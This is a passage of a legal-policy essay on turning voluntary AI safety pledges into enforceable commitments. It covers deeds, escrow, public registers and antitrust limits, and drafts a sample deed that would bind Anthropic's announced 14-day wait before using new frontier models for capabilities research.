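A zero in these figures means only that the researchers found too little published evidence, not that the company broke a promise. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights, and some of the sixteen largely don't develop models. The scores can also overstate a company's compliance. One indicator is whether it "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and probably any company could publish something to that effect. A company would also get the point for work it would have done without the commitments.

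The trigger also changed for the companies that joined in September. The White House measured their new models against each company's own best model instead of the industry frontier, so a company with a weak model had duties much sooner than a company with a strong one.

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point if it published nothing, but in court that would usually help the company, because the person suing has to prove the breach. A drafter can reverse this by making disclosure part of the promise. If a developer promises to publish an outside audit of its security by 1 June and does not, it has broken its pledge, however good its security is. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example after six months, that commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and that different types of company receive different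 commitments.

### Choosing a legal form

A pledge, however clearly worded, is not a contract if the company gets nothing in return. One solution is for the company to sign a contract with a nonprofit set up to watch it. The nonprofit's promise to monitor the company and report on it is consideration, and the nonprofit can sue because it is a party to the contract. The company should pay several years of the nonprofit's costs in advance, because a nonprofit that depends on it for a yearly donation will be reluctant to sue.

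But the watchdog loses nothing when the developer skips a test, so a court might award it only a token sum unless the contract fixes an amount. American courts enforce a fixed amount if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it was meant to punish. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, a driver who had stayed almost an hour too long in a free car park. The parking company had lost nothing, but the court found that it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time and that the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. A safety watchdog could similarly argue that it has a legitimate interest in making the developer run its tests.

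English law also allows a company to sign a deed, which makes a promise binding even if the company receives nothing in return. The document must make clear that it is a deed, and either two authorized people or one director and a witness must sign it for the company. The beneficiary then has twelve years to sue instead of the usual six. A company can make a deed on its own, in favor of a group such as all businesses that use certain patents. English judges will award damages for breach of a deed, but they won't order a company to perform a promise if it received nothing in return. Paying the company £1 can solve this. In most American states, sealed documents once had a similar effect but no longer do.

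A public license is the best form for a pledge that gives people permission to use something. In spring 2020 a group of scientists and lawyers, including Contreras, launched the Open COVID Pledge. Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies promised free use of intellectual property for fighting the pandemic, and carried out the promise through a license. The group's standard license was to last until one year after the WHO declared the pandemic over, but no later than 1 January 2023 unless the company extended it. Unlike Moderna's rivals, a manufacturer therefore knew the latest date on which its permission could end. The WHO did not end its emergency until May 2023, so the date turned out to be a little early. An AI developer could use a similar license for its patents or for a model it has already built, but a license can't oblige the developer to test anything.

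Escrow would be useful for a promise to release a model later. Business customers sometimes ask a software supplier to deposit its source code with a neutral agent, who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. In August 2025, xAI could have deposited the weights of Grok 3 with irrevocable instructions to publish them in six months. The agent would have had to release them even if Musk changed his mind or forgot. Storing weights with another firm creates a risk of theft, so this makes sense only for models the company already considers safe to publish. A trust offers more protection because the trustees own the property. If a company transferred its patents to trustees who had to license them to everyone, it could no longer enforce those patents.

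A developer can also put a promise in its charter. Shareholders can ask a Delaware court to stop a company from doing something its charter forbids, and the directors can't delete the clause without a shareholder vote. But shareholders who would profit from the forbidden act have little reason to sue and may vote to delete the clause. The developer could guard against this by issuing one special share to a watchdog and requiring the watchdog's consent to any change. A charter is too cumbersome for a testing schedule, but it could hold a simple prohibition meant to last for decades.

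Large customers can demand promises in their own contracts. A bank might make a developer guarantee that outsiders have tested every model it supplies, and let the bank cancel and get a refund if they haven't. Because the bank has paid for the service, it can easily show consideration and probably some loss. But it might accept a discount instead of complaining, which wouldn't help anyone else.

Breaking a promise in a US government contract can be much riskier. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment owes three times the government's loss, and an employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The former employee who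 brought the case received $2.61 million. If a developer's government contract incorporated its safety framework, its engineers would have a similar reason to report a test the company falsely claimed to have run.

### A public register of pledges

Even a well-drafted pledge is of little use to people who have never heard of it or can't prove what it said. Contreras identifies three dangers for patent pledges: obscurity, impermanence, and the sale of the patents to someone else. He proposes a state-sponsored public registry of the pledges he thinks courts should enforce, with government incentives for companies to register. A dated entry would establish a pledge's wording, and anyone buying the patent could look it up.

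Britain already has something similar for individual patents. An owner can have the official register record that anyone is entitled to a license, on terms that the patent office will set if the two sides can't agree. In return, the owner pays half the normal renewal fees. To cancel the entry, the owner must pay the fees it saved and get the consent of any existing licensees, which protects those who already rely on the license.

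A registry would be useful for AI pledges too. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep, and governments have published differing texts of the Paris Call. But developers pay no renewal fee on a safety framework, so the state would need to offer another incentive, perhaps an advantage when bidding for government contracts. Without one, a company would have little reason to register a pledge if registration made it easier to enforce.

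### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. In a newsletter post, Parekh (2026, *AI*) writes that the wait starts when Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, and that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during it. The Straits Times (2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

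Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting group's model and calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

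The statement is very weak as a legal promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral", so nobody gave anything in return for them, and Anthropic didn't make the promise to anyone in particular. He adds that "we hope to formalize" the steps "over time", which suggests that the company has not yet done so. The wait is an experiment, which Anthropic could end at any time by announcing that it had learned enough. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, likewise describes the company as "experimenting with new speed limits".

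The terms are also vague. Whether a model advances the frontier depends on if Anthropic compares it with its own best model, a rival's, or models that no company has released. Training has no clear end, because developers keep refining a model after the main run and can use unfinished versions. Much of what makes a model safer, such as training it to follow instructions more reliably, also makes it more capable, so it isn't clear which research has to wait.

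A regulator could still accuse Anthropic of deception if it claimed to be waiting when it wasn't. Investors might also be able to sue, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. But neither could make Anthropic continue the experiment.

### A binding version

The example pledge below is an English deed between Anthropic and an imaginary nonprofit, the Foundation. In the example, Anthropic has paid the Foundation's costs for three years and deposited $70 million with an escrow agent in London.

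1. Anthropic promises the Foundation that it will not use a Covered Model for Capabilities Research until the Waiting Period has ended. In return, the Foundation pays Anthropic £1 and promises to monitor its compliance. Both intend this deed to bind them legally.
2. A Covered Model is any model that scores more than two points higher on the tests in Schedule 1 than the best model that has completed a Waiting Period. Schedule 1 names the model that serves as the first baseline. A model that Anthropic has not tested is a Covered Model.
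3. The Waiting Period begins when Anthropic notifies the Foundation in writing that it has finished training the model. It lasts 14 full days.
4. Capabilities Research means any use of a model that a competent researcher would expect to raise another model's score on those tests. It does not include safety or security work that Anthropic describes in a written record before starting it.
5. Anthropic will log every use of a Covered Model and show the logs to an evaluator whom the Foundation appoints. Within 30 days after each Waiting Period, the evaluator will publish a finding that Anthropic kept clause 1, broke it, or provided too little evidence to tell. Anthropic may redact the evidence but not the finding.
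6. This deed lasts until 31 December 2029. Anthropic may end it earlier by giving 180 days' public notice, but it will still cover every model whose training began before the notice expired. The Foundation may exempt a model in an emergency if it publishes its reasons.
7. This deed binds Anthropic's successors, and Anthropic will make its affiliates comply with it. Anthropic will not sell a Covered Model, or license one for Capabilities Research, to anyone who has not signed the same promise.
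8. For each day on which Anthropic breaks clause 1, the escrow agent will pay the Foundation $5 million. If Anthropic provides too little evidence, the agent will pay for all 14 days. The Foundation will spend the money on independent safety testing, and Anthropic will refill the account. The Foundation may also seek an injunction.
9. No other statement by Anthropic, including a disclaimer in a press release, limits this deed.
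10. English law governs this deed, and the English courts will decide disputes about it.

The baseline in clause 2 stops Anthropic from avoiding the wait by improving its models in small steps. Without it, the company could adopt five models in a row, each one point better than the last, and never wait. Clause 1 bans the research until the wait has ended, not only during the 14 days, so Anthropic can't start early by using an unfinished version.

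Clause 5 reflects a recent experience with outside evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Amodei's promise to let outsiders examine Anthropic's safety practices from the inside. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The deed gives the evaluator a similar right to disclose one simple finding.

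The evaluator could start from the figures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. If the team developing the next model suddenly used far more computing power during a Waiting Period, the evaluator would know to read that team's logs first.

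### A breach, a change of mind and a sale

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model in March 2027 and notifies the Foundation. On the sixth day, engineers have the model rewrite the training code for its successor, and they keep doing so until the Waiting Period ends. Under the November statement, outsiders might never find out, and nobody could sue for breach of the promise. Under the deed, the evaluator finds the work in the logs, and Anthropic owes the Foundation $45 million for the nine days.

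Anthropic's lawyers might argue that the code made training more secure, but they would need a written record from before the work began. They might also attack the $5 million a day as a penalty. The Foundation would cite the parking case and argue that the daily charge exists to make the company wait. That argument would probably be good, but $45 million is far more than the £85 in the parking case, and a judge would want to know how the parties had chosen the figure. An injunction would be less useful than the money, because the Foundation might not discover the breach until the 14 days were nearly over.

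Suppose a rival releases a much stronger model and Anthropic publishes a blog post updating its policy. The November statement would stop applying that day. The deed would still bind Anthropic for 180 days, and longer for models already in training. Anthropic could still break the promise and pay $70 million for each model, which might be cheap for a company that expected to earn billions from being first. The Foundation would then need its injunction. English judges are usually willing to enforce a promise not to do something, and this time the company would have announced its intentions in advance.

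Anthropic could also ask the Foundation to release it from its pledge, just as the parties to a windfall clause might renegotiate, so the company should have no say in choosing the Foundation's directors.

The effect of a sale depends on what the buyer acquires. If another company bought all of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic would still exist and the deed would still bind it. In a merger, the surviving company would normally take over Anthropic's obligations. But someone who buys only a company's assets doesn't usually take on its contracts, so a buyer could acquire the weights and leave the promise with a company that has no assets. Clause 7 forbids this unless the buyer signs. If Anthropic ignored the clause, the Foundation could ask a court to block the sale, and it might be able to sue a buyer that knowingly helped Anthropic break its promise. A buyer that knew nothing about the deed would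 probably be free to use the model immediately.

None of this deals with the weakness that Gould and Bostock identified, because making a promise binding doesn't broaden it. Anthropic could keep every clause and still use its previous model for research throughout the 14 days.

### What a binding pledge costs

Anthropic had sensible reasons for calling the wait an experiment. It may discover that 14 days is too short to be useful, or that its staff can't separate safety work from capabilities work. Lifland thinks the wait is valuable partly because it lets the company practice. Under the deed, Anthropic would need to get the Foundation's agreement to any improvements or let the notice period run, and meanwhile it might owe millions for an honest mistake about which research counted.

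A company that had to make all its pledges this carefully would make fewer of them. On the day he announced the wait, Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, a pause in general releases of new frontier models, and the transfer of over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. Requiring a signed deed for each step might have delayed them all. It seems better to reserve the formal version for the few promises that matter most and let companies try out the rest informally.

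Some promises would be hard to enforce in any form. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, refused to order the owner of the Safeway supermarkets to keep a loss-making store open in Sheffield, although its lease required this. The judges worried that the parties would keep returning to court to argue over whether the company was running the store properly. A promise to conduct serious safety research would raise the same difficulty. The drafter can sometimes avoid it by turning the promise into a prohibition, such as a ban on releasing a model until a named laboratory has published its results.

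The greatest drawback of a unilateral pledge may be commercial, because a company that binds itself to wait doesn't slow down its rivals. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe the "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together.

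### Why rivals can't simply promise together

A joint pledge would slow rivals too, and their exchange of promises would provide the consideration that a contract requires. But the exchange could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to produce less. If four developers agreed not to use their new models for a fixed period, their contract would be strong evidence against them in an antitrust case.

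Governments have already acted against companies for agreeing to slow a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over an alleged agreement to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled by promising not to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

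The AI companies would reply that they were slowing down to protect people, whereas the carmakers had slowed down the cleaner technology. That argument may not help them much in the United States. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. A court might be more receptive to a joint safety standard that let each company develop models as fast as it could meet the standard.

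Even public support for slowing down has led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Parekh writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him within hours. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI six days later, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

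The claim looks weak if the subscribers' only evidence is the statements. Executives who publicly agree that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily agreed to do it, and competitors may lawfully reach the same decision independently. The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, for example by making their chatbots worse or more expensive. But they can request the companies' private messages if the case gets far enough, and antitrust plaintiffs who win damages receive three times their loss.

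The antitrust risk is higher if a company offers to slow down only if its rivals do the same. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to signal that it would end a price war if its only competitor did too. The FTC acted even though no agreement had followed. Anthropic's S-1 reportedly makes most of its plan to pace the frontier conditional on the rest of the industry joining in. That makes business sense, but an antitrust lawyer would prefer an unconditional promise like the 14-day wait.

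Several developers could each sign the deed with the Foundation separately, provided that no company's promise depended on another's. But if the Foundation assured each developer that the others would sign, a court could treat it as the go-between in a single agreement among them.

The government can also reduce the antitrust risk. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and give those who follow them a defense to antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

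Competitors are much freer to ask for a law together than to make an agreement among themselves, because the First Amendment protects their right to petition the government. The developers could jointly ask Congress to impose Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period on all of them. If Congress passed the law, each company would have to wait whether or not it had pledged to.
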